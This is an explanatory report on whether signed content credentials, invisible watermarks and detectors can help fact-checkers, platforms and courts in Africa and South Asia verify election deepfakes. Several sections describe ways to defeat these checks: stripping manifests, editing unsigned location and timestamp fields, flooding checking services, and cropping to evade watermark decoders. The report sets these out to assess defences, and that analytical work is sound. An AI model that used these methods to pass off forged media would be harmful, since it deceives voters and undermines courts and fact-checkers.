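# Content provenance where platforms and courts lack the capacity to verify media

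## What checking a recording requires, and where it breaks down

Content provenance is information about what device or program made a picture, video or sound recording, when it was made, and what anyone did to it afterwards. Makers of cameras and AI generators can attach this information to a file, or hide it in the pixels or the sound. Other software tries to work out the origin from the content alone. In both cases, someone then has to act on the answer, which takes staff, tools, access, money and time. These resources make up the *verification capacity* of a platform, newsroom, court or election body, and they are scarce in many parts of Africa and South Asia.

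During Nigeria's 2023 presidential election, a recording spread in which the opposition candidate Atiku Abubakar and others from his party seemed to be planning to rig the vote. It was a *deepfake*, meaning AI-made or AI-altered media that gives a realistic but false depiction of a person or event. Ohamadike (2026), in *Africa’s dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation*, describes this case and manipulated clips from Ghana's election a year later, in which John Mahama and Mahamudu Bawumia appeared to say things they had not said.

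A clip like these might turn up in a family WhatsApp group two evenings before a vote. Its maker would need a few seconds of the candidate's real voice and a subscription to a voice-cloning service. The service may have marked the file as AI-made, or the maker may have picked one that doesn't. The clip would then pass from phone to phone under end-to-end encryption, where the platform's moderators can't see it. Ohamadike describes a scenario in which someone plays the voice note aloud in a minibus, fifty people hear it, and it reaches another hundred before any fact-checker knows it exists. A listener might also send it to a community radio station, where producers sometimes air such clips unchecked during call-in programmes.

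By this point most of the audience has only heard the recording on someone else's phone or on the radio, and has never had the file. A fact-checker gets a copy the next morning from a reader who got it from a cousin, and she has perhaps a day to decide whether it is genuine. If the losing side goes to court after the votes are counted, a judge has to assess the same file weeks or months later, when the two parties disagree about what it is.

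### The chain of links

A provenance scheme helps in this story only if all of the following hold:

1. **The tool marks the file.** The maker used a generator that marks its output (or, for a genuine recording, a phone or camera that does).
2. **The mark survives sharing.** Apps compress and convert files, and people take screenshots, trim clips and record one phone with another.
3. **Someone can read it.** The platform, fact-checker or election official has the matching software and permission to use it.
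4. **The result reaches the viewer in time.** That means before the vote, and preferably before the viewer forwards the clip.
5. **An institution accepts it.** A court, election commission or newsroom is willing to rely on the reading.

The chain holds only if all five links hold. If each held four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real links are neither equal nor independent, and a maker who wants to deceive will look for the weakest. Still, a method could pass a good laboratory test of one link and do very little for the people in the minibus, because the other links can fail.

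### What the tools are

People use the names of these tools loosely, which causes problems later. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a Microsoft technical report, distinguishes between provenance metadata, watermarks and fingerprints.

*Provenance metadata* is information attached to a file about how, when or with what tool someone made and edited it. Anyone can rewrite the older kinds, such as the Exif data in photographs. Content Credentials, which follow the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), put a cryptographically signed record, the *manifest*, inside the file. The signature fails verification if anyone tampers with the record. A valid manifest doesn't prove that the content is true. As Young and colleagues point out, viewers' trust in the content depends on how much they trust whoever signed the manifest.

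A *watermark* is part of the content itself. It can be visible, like a logo in the corner, or it can be a change to the pixels or sound that is too slight for people to notice but that a matching decoder can detect, even after some alteration. An invisible watermark carries a little provenance data, or at least an ID number that links to a fuller record elsewhere. Its owner decides whether to give the decoder to its own staff, a licensed group such as journalists, or the public, and that decision may matter more to a small newsroom than how robust the watermark is.

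A *fingerprint* is a short code that a program computes from a file's content, without adding anything to the file. The program then looks for the same or a similar code in a database, so it can recognise a clip only if somebody has already catalogued it. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the possible matches, since different files can produce the same code.

A *detector* is software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made or altered it. It does not require the maker's cooperation, which makes it especially useful when the maker is dishonest. However, its estimate is not backed by any record of the content's origin.

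None of these helps much against a *cheapfake*, which is deceptive media made without AI, such as old footage with a new caption or a forged news graphic. *What Gets Fact-Checked?* (allAfrica, 2026) describes old videos of violence that recirculate every couple of years as breaking news, without their original date and place. A detector could correctly classify such a video as free of AI, but the viewer still wouldn't know when or where it was filmed.

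Young and colleagues found no foolproof method among those they studied. An attacker can strip a mark, or forge one so that a genuine recording looks synthetic or a synthetic one looks genuine. An attacker can also flood the checking service until it stops responding, which the researchers suggest could prepare the way for a time-sensitive disinformation campaign. The last two days before an election would be an obvious time to try this.

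### What "working" may mean

A good outcome for the clip could mean at least four different things, and a tool can achieve one of them while failing at the others.

*Warning viewers* means showing an AI label (a notice that AI made or altered the content) to people who never asked for a check, in time for it to matter. This task demands the most speed and scale, and a *false positive* (genuine content that a tool wrongly reports as AI-made) does damage in front of the largest audience.

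*Helping a fact-checker debunk* the clip requires much less. One trained person examines one file, and a signal too weak for a public label can still be good enough for her, because she can also call the campaign or search for the speech from which the forger took the voice. Young and colleagues recommend that companies give forensic investigators access to lower-confidence signals but keep those signals off public displays.

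*Clearing a genuine recording* becomes necessary when, for example, a candidate claims that AI made a recording of something he really said. (The advantage he gains by this is known as the *liar's dividend*.) Finding no AI mark proves little, because a fake may never have had one or may have lost it as it was shared. A mark made by the recording device at the moment of capture would be more useful. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera or recorder cannot supply high-confidence provenance, and that the device needs secure hardware inside it. A polling agent's own phone is unlikely to meet that requirement.

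*Giving proof to a court or election body* usually allows more time, though an election body may have to rule before polling day. The standard is higher, and there is an opponent whose job is to attack the evidence. Someone has to explain what the tool does and how often it errs, and account for how the file got from a phone to the courtroom. The outcome depends on whether the institution accepts the tool's reading, and the viewer's app and its labels hardly matter.

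Saying that a scheme "works" means little without saying which task it works for. Much of the disagreement over watermarks and credentials looks smaller once each side specifies the task, but some remains.

### How recordings reach people

Afrobarometer's *How Africans get their news is changing* gives the broadest figures on news in Africa, based on surveys in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025. Respondents could name several sources, so the shares overlap.

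| Source of news | Share who use it every day or a few times a week |
|---|---|
| Radio | 59% |
| Television | 53% |
| Social media | 50% |
| Other internet sources | 38% |
| Newspapers | 13% |

Radio also reaches women, rural residents, poorer people and those with less schooling better than any other medium. This is a problem for every scheme that ends in a label, because a radio cannot display one. If a station airs the clip, only the producer could have seen a warning. Radio use fell by ten percentage points over a decade in the 28 countries that Afrobarometer surveyed throughout, but the growth of digital news has also slowed, so it would be rash to plan as if the shift from radio to digital were nearly complete.

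The figures for closed messaging are higher but less reliable. In the 2026 Digital News Report, an annual online survey, 62% of Kenyan respondents used WhatsApp for news, up from 46% a year earlier and compared with a global average of 26%, according to Eastleigh Voice's *YouTube overtakes Facebook as Kenya's top digital news platform in 2026*. The figure for India was 56%, according to The News Minute's *India gets 58% news from YouTube, 56% on WhatsApp*. Neither sample is nationally representative. The methodological note in the Reuters Institute's *Country and market data* (2026) describes the respondents in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa as younger English speakers, and the Kenyan and Nigerian samples have an upper age limit of 50. The institute also had to repeat its questions about individual platforms in March, after it found a fault in how the first round had presented the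 brands. Kenya's 16-point rise in one year may be real, but these problems give some reason to doubt it.

The survey does support the claim that WhatsApp is a main channel for news among connected, English-speaking Indians and Kenyans. People's Archive of Rural India's *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2025* (2025) notes that in the previous year's edition, 53% of the Indian sample named WhatsApp as the biggest source of false or misleading information, the highest share in any market. That measures suspicion, and the actual amount of false material in those chats could be larger or smaller than the figure suggests.

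Checking a recording also depends on the viewer's phone. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), from the trade body for mobile operators, reports that 42% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa and 58% in South Asia used mobile internet on their own device in 2024. Of the mobile internet users in Sub-Saharan Africa, 60% were on a 3G smartphone or a feature phone (a basic handset with some internet functions), compared with 16% worldwide. A further 9% of the world's population went online only on a shared phone or someone else's. Any plan that requires viewers to tap an icon, read a manifest or upload a clip to a checking site has to work under these conditions.

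Better phones will not arrive quickly. By the end of 2025, an entry-level internet handset cost the poorest fifth of people in Sub-Saharan Africa 76% of a month's income, and 44% across low- and middle-income countries as a whole, GSMA reported in September 2026. Prices have risen since then because of demand for memory chips from AI data centres. Young and colleagues list the Google Pixel 10, the Leica M11-P and the Canon EOS R1 among the devices with built-in C2PA signing, and few people who record a scuffle at a rural polling station will have a device like these.

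People with cheap phones or slow connections are also more likely to use "lite" apps, which companies strip down to save data. In July 2024 Madung, Agosti and Romano, in research for the non-profits Mozilla and AI Forensics, compared TikTok Lite with the full app and found that the light version, which they said had more than a billion users, lacked the labels for AI-generated content, among other protections. The finding is more than two years old, and TikTok may have changed the app since. It still shows how the fourth link can break, because a platform can label media in its full app and omit the labels from the version made for cheaper phones and slower connections.

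### Africa and South Asia are not one case

Media use varies enough around these averages to change which step in checking a recording fails first. According to GSMA, rural adults in 2024 were 48% less likely than urban adults to use mobile internet in Sub-Saharan Africa, and 15% less likely in South Asia. Almost 30% of the whole population used mobile internet in West Africa, compared with 16% in Central Africa. In Benin, 72% of people regularly get news from radio and 46% from social media, according to Channel Africa's *Radio remains king in Benin despite boom in social media use*, a much larger lead for radio than in the 38-country average.

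India added more than 100 million 5G devices in 2024, so an in-app label is far more likely to reach a viewer there than in rural Central Africa, for example. But in the same year, the gender gap in smartphone ownership across South Asia widened from 34% to 40%. GSMA attributes this mainly to India, where ownership rose slightly among men but not among women. The Reuters Institute's *Alarm bells are ringing* also counts 780 languages in the Indian media market, and many of their speakers will not understand a warning in English.

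Institutions vary as much as audiences do. The study that allAfrica carried is based on interviews with 19 fact-checkers in Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, enough to learn how experienced people see the job but too few to measure how common any view is. In Kenya, one organisation runs channels where the public can send in viral photos and memes, and large newsrooms bring in specialists to teach their journalists to trace images and videos. Nigerian fact-checkers who work inside newsrooms tend to treat checking as one task among others. The Cameroonian respondents mostly avoid politics out of fear and check rumours about road accidents and footballers instead. If the forged voice were a Cameroonian minister's, a fact-checker there might get a clear reading from a working decoder and still decide not to publish.

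## The case for signed credentials

Fact-checkers need time to prove that a recording is forged, and in a place like Cameroon they also need courage. Advocates of signed credentials would rather start by authenticating genuine recordings. If a broadcaster signs its footage when it publishes it, anyone with the right software can later confirm that a copy came from that broadcaster and hasn't been changed since. The software checks the signature mathematically, so it doesn't require a forensic expert or a judgment about whether a voice sounds right.

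The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026), which sets technical standards for news media, gives publishers three reasons to adopt Content Credentials. The credentials can show that a file is unmodified, link it to its publisher even when it appears on another site, and keep captions, dates and rights information attached to it. The second reason is directly relevant to forged news graphics. If an outlet signed every graphic it published, a rival newsroom could confirm a real one in seconds. A missing signature would be weaker evidence of forgery, because a genuine graphic can lose its signed manifest as it circulates.

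The standard is also open, unlike a watermark whose owner decides who gets the decoder. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* argues that only an open specification could have solved the problem. Its publisher, the Content Authenticity Initiative, is a group of more than 6,000 members that promotes the standard. The official checking site runs on the user's own computer and never uploads the file, according to *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA*, a European Broadcasting Union report by Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues (2025). A fact-checker at a small newsroom can therefore test a sensitive recording without needing a licence or handing the file to a foreign company.

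### Inside a manifest

C2PA (2025), in a reply to critics from its technical working group, divides a manifest into assertions, a claim and a signature.

*Assertions* are the signer's statements about the file, such as which device made it, when, and whether AI was involved. The standard defines twenty kinds and lets makers add their own. The two compulsory kinds are a list of actions, such as "created", "edited" or "published", and the *hard binding*, which holds a *hash* of the content, a short code that software computes from the file's bytes. This kind of hash changes completely if a single byte changes, unlike a fingerprint, which tolerates small changes to a picture.

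The signing software hashes each assertion, lists the hashes in a record called the *claim*, and signs the claim with a private key that only the signer should have. Since one of the assertions contains the hash of the picture, this single signature protects both the assertions and the picture.

A signature is useful only if people know whose it is. A *certificate* links the key to a named signer, and a certificate authority issues it after checking who the applicant is. Websites prove their identity to browsers with the same type of certificate. Anyone can make a certificate, so C2PA keeps a *trust list* of authorities that meet its requirements. A separate time-stamping authority can add a signed record that the manifest existed at a certain moment, which keeps the manifest verifiable after the certificate expires.

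A checking tool then works roughly as follows:

1. It finds the manifest and reads its structure.
2. It hashes the assertions again and compares the results with the claim.
3. It verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate.
4. It traces the certificate back to an authority on the trust list.
5. It hashes the content again and compares the result with the hard binding.

docs.rs' *ValidationState*, a page of documentation for programmers, gives the three possible results as "invalid", "valid" and "trusted". A manifest is "valid" if the calculations work out, and "trusted" if its certificate also leads back to a trusted authority. The difference matters a good deal, because a forger with a home-made certificate can reach "valid".

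Under the current rules, only tools (hardware and software) now sign manifests, according to IPTC, so the signature on a newspaper's photo may show only that a particular company's software processed it. The newspaper adds its name in a separate identity assertion, which it signs with a second certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose. To join, an organisation has to show that it publishes journalism, but IPTC does not judge the quality of that journalism.

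Manifests can also carry a file's history. When an editor crops a signed photo, the new manifest can include the original as an "ingredient", along with the result of checking it. This chain can run back to the camera, but IPTC advises publishers, for now, to strip all earlier credentials at publication and add one new manifest, because tools for removing sensitive details such as a source's location are not yet widespread. A reader who checks a photo from a newsroom that follows this advice sees only the newsroom's credential, not the camera's.

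### One photo, one pixel

Suppose a newspaper in Kaduna, in northern Nigeria, publishes a photo of the results sheet on a polling station wall. Its software computes a hash of the picture that begins 4b7e, puts the hash in the manifest and signs the manifest. A reader downloads the file and runs a checking tool, which computes the hash again, gets the same value and reports the manifest as trusted.

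Someone now makes one pixel in the corner slightly darker. No viewer could see the change, but the new hash begins with e21c and looks unrelated to the old one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, such a change flips on average about half of the hash's 256 bits. The tool compares e21c with 4b7e and reports the file as invalid. This result doesn't show whether the change mattered, because a forger who turned a 3 into an 8 on the sheet would get the same result as an editor who brightened the picture.

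The forger could write e21c into the manifest, but then the assertion would no longer match the claim. Rewriting the claim as well would break the signature, and he doesn't have the private key to make a new one. He could sign the altered photo with his own certificate, but it would then carry a different signer's name. Or he could delete the manifest and distribute the photo without it, like nearly every other picture in circulation. That is the easiest option, and C2PA states in its security guidance that the standard does not protect against it.

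An intact signature on the Kaduna photo would not prove that the sheet is genuine or that the caption names the right polling station. Tools that check credentials also give no warning about a deepfake that never had them. CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), which came out of a workshop at Princeton, urges journalists not to treat such tools as definitive classifiers of "real" or "fake".

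When a politician dismisses a genuine recording as AI, a radio station's signature proves only that the station published the recording. The signature is still useful because it rules out later changes to the station's version.

### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA addresses deleted manifests by having the publisher store a copy in an online repository and embed an invisible watermark in the picture. A checking tool uses the watermark's ID number to find the copy. If there is no watermark, the tool can compute a fingerprint of the picture and search for similar entries.

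The system is less open than the rest of the standard. Anyone who knows how a watermark works can remove it, so the durable ones are all commercial products, according to IPTC. The repositories can also be costly to run. The specification currently requires a checking tool to query the service behind every registered watermark, one after another. IPTC describes a possible remedy, an extra open watermark that identifies which service to query, but the specification does not yet include it.

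Young and colleagues worked out how much confidence the combined methods justify. They considered media that an online service had both generated and signed, with a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint that all referred to one another. Attacks and errors could produce 60 combinations of results. Only 20 of these gave high confidence, and they came down to two situations:

- The manifest is present and passes every check, including the comparison of hashes.
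- The manifest is missing, but the watermark leads to a stored copy, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

Both situations require an exact hash match. If a platform deletes the manifest but leaves the picture data unchanged, the watermark can restore full confidence. If a messaging app compresses the picture, the watermark may survive and still lead to the right manifest, but the hashes will differ and the result will drop to low confidence. Young and colleagues want such results kept off public displays. The combination Microsoft favours therefore does little for an ordinary person who receives a forwarded clip, even when every part works.

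A fact-checker might get more out of a low-confidence match, which could lead her to the original's record and perhaps a thumbnail to compare with her copy by eye. She would need access to the matching service, and somebody would need to have signed the original.

### Why the signing device matters

A signature shows that a key signed the file, but the owner may not have controlled the key at the time. C2PA therefore assigns security levels to signing products. A certificate authority examines how a product works and its current state, then records the level in the certificate, so a checking tool could treat a well-guarded service differently from a laptop.

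A company's data centre can reach a high level of assurance because its administrators want the signing service to work honestly. An offline device is harder to secure because the person holding it may be the attacker. As Young and colleagues point out, the owner of an ordinary computer can replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Special hardware can prevent the owner from copying the signing key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using the key on that computer. A false manifest signed this way would pass every mathematical check. Phones are more secure because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has removed the system's built-in restrictions, and can attest that the signing program is unmodified.

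Working offline also weakens the evidence about time. A phone without a connection can't contact a time-stamping authority or obtain proof that its certificate is still good. C2PA lets the user add both later, as long as the certificate has not expired. But if a polling agent photographs a results sheet at noon and finds a signal at nine that night, the stamp would prove only that the photo existed by nine, and a court would have to rely on the phone's own clock for evidence that it was taken at noon.

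Young and colleagues concede that people in high-risk situations often cannot use the safest online services, and they want secure signing on devices to become widely available, including where internet access is intermittent. At the start of 2026, there was no guidance on how a checking tool should show viewers a low security level.

### The 2026 critique

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough critique of the standard so far. The team, mostly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, includes a researcher from the US National Security Agency. They analysed the specification with formal methods (mathematical proof techniques for security protocols) and tested products that C2PA had certified. They concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence.

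They object first that the C2PA standard promises only what they call *weak file integrity*, meaning that a tool can't detect changes inside an "exclusion range", a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover. The range lets people remove private details, such as location, after taking a picture, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores the location there. The researchers changed the location in a signed Pixel photo, and a certified checking tool displayed the false location without any warning. A tool would still detect changes to the pixels in the Kaduna photo, but the photo's value as evidence depends heavily on where and when someone took it.

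An attacker can also replace the timestamp with another one, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Verification tools then show the new date as if it were the original.

Other faults affect the signature itself. After a photographer showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one certified tool still reported the image's signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that C2PA's conformance programme certifies products without a technical review.

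In one of their examples, a picture from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers blame such failures partly on expired certificates, and note that US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Images used as evidence in an election petition could also fail validation if the case lasts a year or more.

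C2PA published a technical defence in September 2025, seven months before this critique, in response to earlier complaints. C2PA argues that certificates of this type have worked for over 30 years, that the specification recommends including proof that a certificate has not been revoked, and that a later timestamp can keep an old manifest valid. These are reasonable answers to the charge that the design is unsound, but they don't resolve the Nikon case, where the safeguard existed and tools could ignore it.

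IPTC said in July 2026 that recent versions have fixed the problems found in early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps. The critics acknowledge that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns. IPTC's response does not address revoked certificates or exclusion ranges.

The evidence so far favours the critics where time, place or long storage matters, and a court case is likely to involve all three. Their findings matter less for the simpler task of confirming, on the day of publication, that a clip came from a particular broadcaster. Even this check can fail if someone has stolen a key and the fact-checker's tool doesn't detect the theft.

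### When the signature and the watermark disagree

Advocates often recommend using signed metadata and watermarks together, so that one can make up for the other's failures. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the two conflict. They generated 500 images with AI and tested each under seven conditions, for 3,500 test images in all. In four of the conditions, a manifest with a valid signature described the image as human-edited and did not mention AI, while a watermark in the pixels identified it as AI-made.

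Each signal passed its own check. When the researchers submitted one of these images to the public Content Credentials checking site, it displayed the image as human-edited. The site also warned that it didn't recognise the signer, because the team had used a home-made certificate. A certificate from a trusted authority would have removed the warning but not the contradiction. C2PA requires every manifest to list actions, but according to Nemecek and colleagues it doesn't require signers to disclose that an image began as AI output.

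They propose that tools read both signals and compare them:

| Manifest | AI watermark | Result of the joint check |
|---|---|---|
| None, or invalid | Not found | No evidence either way |
| None, or invalid | Found | Evidence of AI, with no signed history |
| Valid | Not found | The manifest is the only evidence |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | The two agree |
| Valid, no mention of AI | Found | Contradiction, flagged for review |

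The joint check correctly classified all 3,500 images, including 2,000 contradictory ones. The team had compressed, cropped or simulated a screenshot of three-quarters of the contradictory images. The set-up partly explains the perfect score, because the researchers tested only still images and used one robust watermark, for which they had the decoder. A newsroom would face many watermarks and have decoders for few of them. An attacker could also remove the watermark, which would produce the case in the third row of the table, where nothing contradicts the misleading manifest.

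Still, the rule is simple, and a checking site with access to a decoder could adopt it easily. The site would have to present a contradiction as a reason to look closer, because even a trivial edit can add an AI watermark to a genuine photo.

### What it costs and who signs

IPTC estimates that the certificate a publisher needs for its identity assertion costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year. Most of the expense is in fitting the signing software into the newsroom's production system. Staff have to make sure that the website doesn't delete the manifest after signing and that every resized version of a picture is signed too. IPTC lists seven commercial tools that can sign content, but knows of only one with built-in support for the method it recommends. A national broadcaster can manage this work, but it would be hard for the Nigerian newsrooms where checking is one task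 among several.

Some large organisations already use signed credentials. France Télévisions signs the video of its daily news broadcast, and OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach credentials to the output of their AI tools. In October 2026 the British government announced in Government Communications' *Content Credentials* that it would trial them on its own material. An election commission could do the same with its results and notices. It has good reason to worry about impostors, and because it publishes from a few known accounts, it would avoid most of the difficulties with phones and offline signing.

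Signed pictures are very rare on ordinary news sites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports on an automated survey that had covered 6,845 images from news websites by 1 July 2026. Fifteen of them (0.22%) had a manifest. Thirteen of those were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its hash, which typically happens when a publisher's own delivery network compresses the picture again.

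Of the fifteen signed images, OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. Four of the fifteen came from IPTC's own website. Six came from news sites in Africa and South Asia: two each from Mauriactu in Mauritania and Le Pays in Chad, and one each from 237actu in Cameroon and the Kathmandu Post in Nepal. None of the signing certificates belonged to those newsrooms. Most likely, staff had made or edited the pictures with software that signs automatically, and the credentials survived publication without anyone planning it.

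The survey can't show that no newsroom in these regions signs its work. It covered only still images, so it would have missed France Télévisions, and it didn't check manifests for a publisher's identity assertion. But IPTC's list of notable users doesn't include an African or South Asian publisher either, and IPTC scheduled its 2026 events for newsrooms in Toronto, Bergen and Tokyo.

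## The case for invisible watermarks

Few newsrooms sign their pictures, but several large AI companies automatically mark their generators' output. By May 2026, Google had put its invisible watermark, *SynthID*, on more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years' worth of audio (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Users didn't have to install or switch on anything. A handful of companies can therefore mark a great many fakes as they are created, without help from the forger, the phone maker or the messaging app.

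Advocates also like that a watermark is in the pixels or the sound, so it can survive when an app or a screenshot discards the manifest. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, call AI watermarks functionally opposite to digital signatures, because a watermark should still be readable after alterations that would break a signature.

A positive reading from a watermark decoder is strong evidence that a particular company's tool processed the file. The decoder looks for a pattern that the toolmaker added on purpose, which, as Susser and colleagues explain, often allows the watermark's owner to guarantee a limit on false positives. AI detectors instead look for flaws typical of AI output, which a genuine recording can share by coincidence. A fact-checker who gets a positive watermark reading on a suspicious voice note can tell her readers which company's tool processed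 it, and readers with access to the same decoder can repeat the test.

Detecting a watermark doesn't show how much of a clip is artificial. OpenAI, which adopted the SynthID watermark for its own images and audio, warns that the signal shows only that one of its tools processed the file. For video and audio, Google's checking site also shows which segments carry the watermark.

### Encoder, decoder and payload

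*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built its watermark for pictures. An *encoder* takes a finished picture and produces a copy that looks the same but has a pattern in its pixels. A *decoder* takes any picture and estimates whether the pattern is there. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can be used with any generator, including another company's. The decoder needs neither the original picture nor the prompt, which is essential for fact-checkers because they almost never have the original.

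The pattern can also carry a *payload*, a short message in bits, such as the name of the model that made the picture or an ID number for looking up a stored manifest. SynthID treats detecting the mark and reading the payload as separate problems, because a decoder may be able to detect the mark in a damaged picture even when it can't read the payload.

Designers have to trade off how invisible the mark is, how much damage it survives and how many bits it holds. A stronger mark changes the picture more, and at some point people notice. Gowal and colleagues say that companies compete on picture quality and that watermarking can become an afterthought, so the mark must not make pictures look worse.

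### How many bits have to match

The decoder's owner also has to choose a *threshold*, the amount of evidence needed to report a mark. Suppose every marked picture contains the same 48 bits. The decoder reads 48 bits from a picture and reports a mark if at least 41 match the expected ones.

In an unmarked picture, each bit is like a coin toss, so about 24 will match by luck. The chance of 41 or more is the number of ways to get that many matches, divided by the number of possible 48-bit strings:

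P(false alarm) = [C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ = 87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

That is about 3 false alarms in 10 million. A platform that checked 100 million genuine pictures would wrongly flag about 31 of them.

When people reshare a marked picture, compression and resizing make the decoder misread some bits, but it can still detect the mark with up to seven errors. If each bit has a 10% chance of flipping, the average picture has 4.8 errors and the decoder finds the mark 90% of the time. If the chance is 20%, the average is 9.6 errors and the detection rate drops to 23%.

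The owner could get most of these back by requiring only 36 matches:

| Matches required | False alarms per 100 million unmarked pictures | Marks found if 10% of bits flip | Marks found if 20% of bits flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 of 48 | about 31 | 90% | 23% |
| 36 of 48 | about 36,000 | 99.9% | 85% |

A public label that produced 36,000 false accusations would be hard to defend. A fact-checker with one file might well prefer the looser rule, but Google's checking site reports only "detected" or "not detected", so she can't tell a picture that narrowly fails the test from one with no watermark.

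The arithmetic assumes that bits flip independently, but cropping, for example, can destroy a whole region of the pattern at once. The bits read from an unmarked image don't behave exactly like coin tosses, so researchers usually also measure the false-alarm rate on real unmarked images.

### What marks survive

The most impressive figure comes from Google's own test. Rijo reports that SynthID-O, the variant for partner companies, had a detection rate of 99.72% across worst-case transformations, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. Google set the false-positive rate at 0.1%, which would mean 100,000 false alarms per 100 million unmarked pictures. It has not said that its public site uses the same setting.

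AI editing might seem a worse threat to watermarks than compression, because an editor can redraw the entire picture. Lee and Cho (2026) tested eight watermarks from the academic literature against AI editing at Seoul National University, in *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing*. They used 100 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photos, and made five kinds of edit for each with five AI editors, such as swapping an object, the background or the style. They then damaged each edited image in seven separate ways, including JPEG compression, blurring and changes of brightness.

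At the main settings, seven of the eight marks were still detectable in at least 98.6% of images after the edit alone. The additional damage separated them:

- Four marks remained detectable in more than 99% of images on average.
- One, called HSTR, remained in 93–97%, depending on the editor.
- Two more, ZoDiac and PRC, remained in 80–93%.
- Tree-Ring, which had already dropped to 63–80% after the edit, fell to 36–47%.

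In another test, one editor changed the same images five times in a row. Tree-Ring's detection rate fell from 98% to 6%, while five of the other watermarks stayed at 100%.

These results support the advocates' case by showing that a well-designed mark can survive ordinary AI editing. A newsroom can't use them to predict how a commercial mark will perform, though, because neither SynthID nor Meta's watermark was among the eight. At the target false-positive rate of 1%, an election commission that checked 1,000 genuine photos would get about ten false alarms. The seven distortions also leave out cropping, which almost anyone with a phone can do.

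Reuters tested cropping in July 2026 on Meta's watermark, Content Seal. GDN Online reported that Reuters journalists generated 40 images with Meta's Muse Image and submitted them to Meta's public detector, which verified all 40. After the journalists cropped the images to between a third and a half of their original size, the detector missed 55% of them. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a guide from the European Broadcasting Union's verification service. Removing half of a picture is heavy cropping, but cropping a group photo to show one politician can remove that much.

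Siwei Lyu, a forensics researcher, told Reuters that such changes weaken a watermark, though how much depends on its design (University at Buffalo, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*, 2026). EBU Spotlight also saw SynthID fail on a photo of a screen showing a Google-made image. That is a single observation, but it deserves a proper test because people often copy pictures this way.

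None of these studies tested watermarks against a deliberate attacker. An attacker is more likely to remove a mark than compression is, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that perfect security is impossible. They aim to make the main attacks difficult and resource-intensive, and they also list forged marks as a threat. Watermarks are therefore most useful against people who pick a convenient tool without knowing or thinking about watermarks. Such people may well make a large share of election fakes, though not necessarily the most carefully planned ones.

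### Why a clean result proves so little

A file without a detectable mark may still be AI-made, for several reasons:

- The generator never added a mark. Some companies don't use watermarks, and a model that someone runs on their own computer need not add one.
- The file has another company's mark, which this decoder can't read.
- The generator made the file before its owner started marking.
- Cropping, compression or editing has damaged the mark.
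- There wasn't enough material. OpenAI gets its best audio results from clips of 10 to 60 seconds, and a short voice note may not be long enough.

The companies don't always explain the limits of watermark detection well. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for its Gemini app, says that if the app finds no SynthID mark, Google AI didn't create or edit the picture or video. Further down, the page correctly says that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations. A user who reads only the first statement could accept a fake as authentic.

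A positive watermark reading is much stronger evidence than a negative one, as an example with invented but plausible numbers shows. Suppose a fact-checker thinks there is a 50% chance that a clip is AI-made. She estimates that 40% of such fakes come from tools whose watermarks she can check, and that three-quarters of those watermarks survive until the clip reaches her. Then only 30% of fakes would give a positive reading. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, a positive reading raises her estimate from 50% to more than 99%. A negative reading lowers it only to about 41%, so it does little to clear a genuine recording.

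### Secret decoders and public ones

A fact-checker in Yaoundé can't use a company's decoder if the company keeps it secret, but publishing it lets anyone who wants to remove a watermark test whether the attempt has worked and study how the decoder works.

Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Google DeepMind, asked whether this dilemma is avoidable in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*. They wanted a mark that survives ordinary changes, that nobody can forge without a secret key, and that anyone can freely check. Signed metadata meets the last two conditions but is easily lost. Existing watermarks survive better, but releasing their decoders weakens their security. The team found no existing scheme that meets all three conditions.

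They then designed one on paper:

1. A program computes a fingerprint of the picture, a short code that tolerates small changes.
2. The publisher signs this code with a private key.
3. An encoder hides the code and the signature in the picture.
4. Anyone can extract both, verify the signature with the public key, and compare the hidden code with a new one computed from their own copy.

The checking software would contain no secrets, so a newsroom could run it on its own computer. The researchers prove that the scheme would work if its components were good enough. At present they aren't, because an attacker can make two different pictures produce matching codes, and a real signature for one picture could then be used to authenticate the other. They conclude that fixing this would take a major advance in deep learning.

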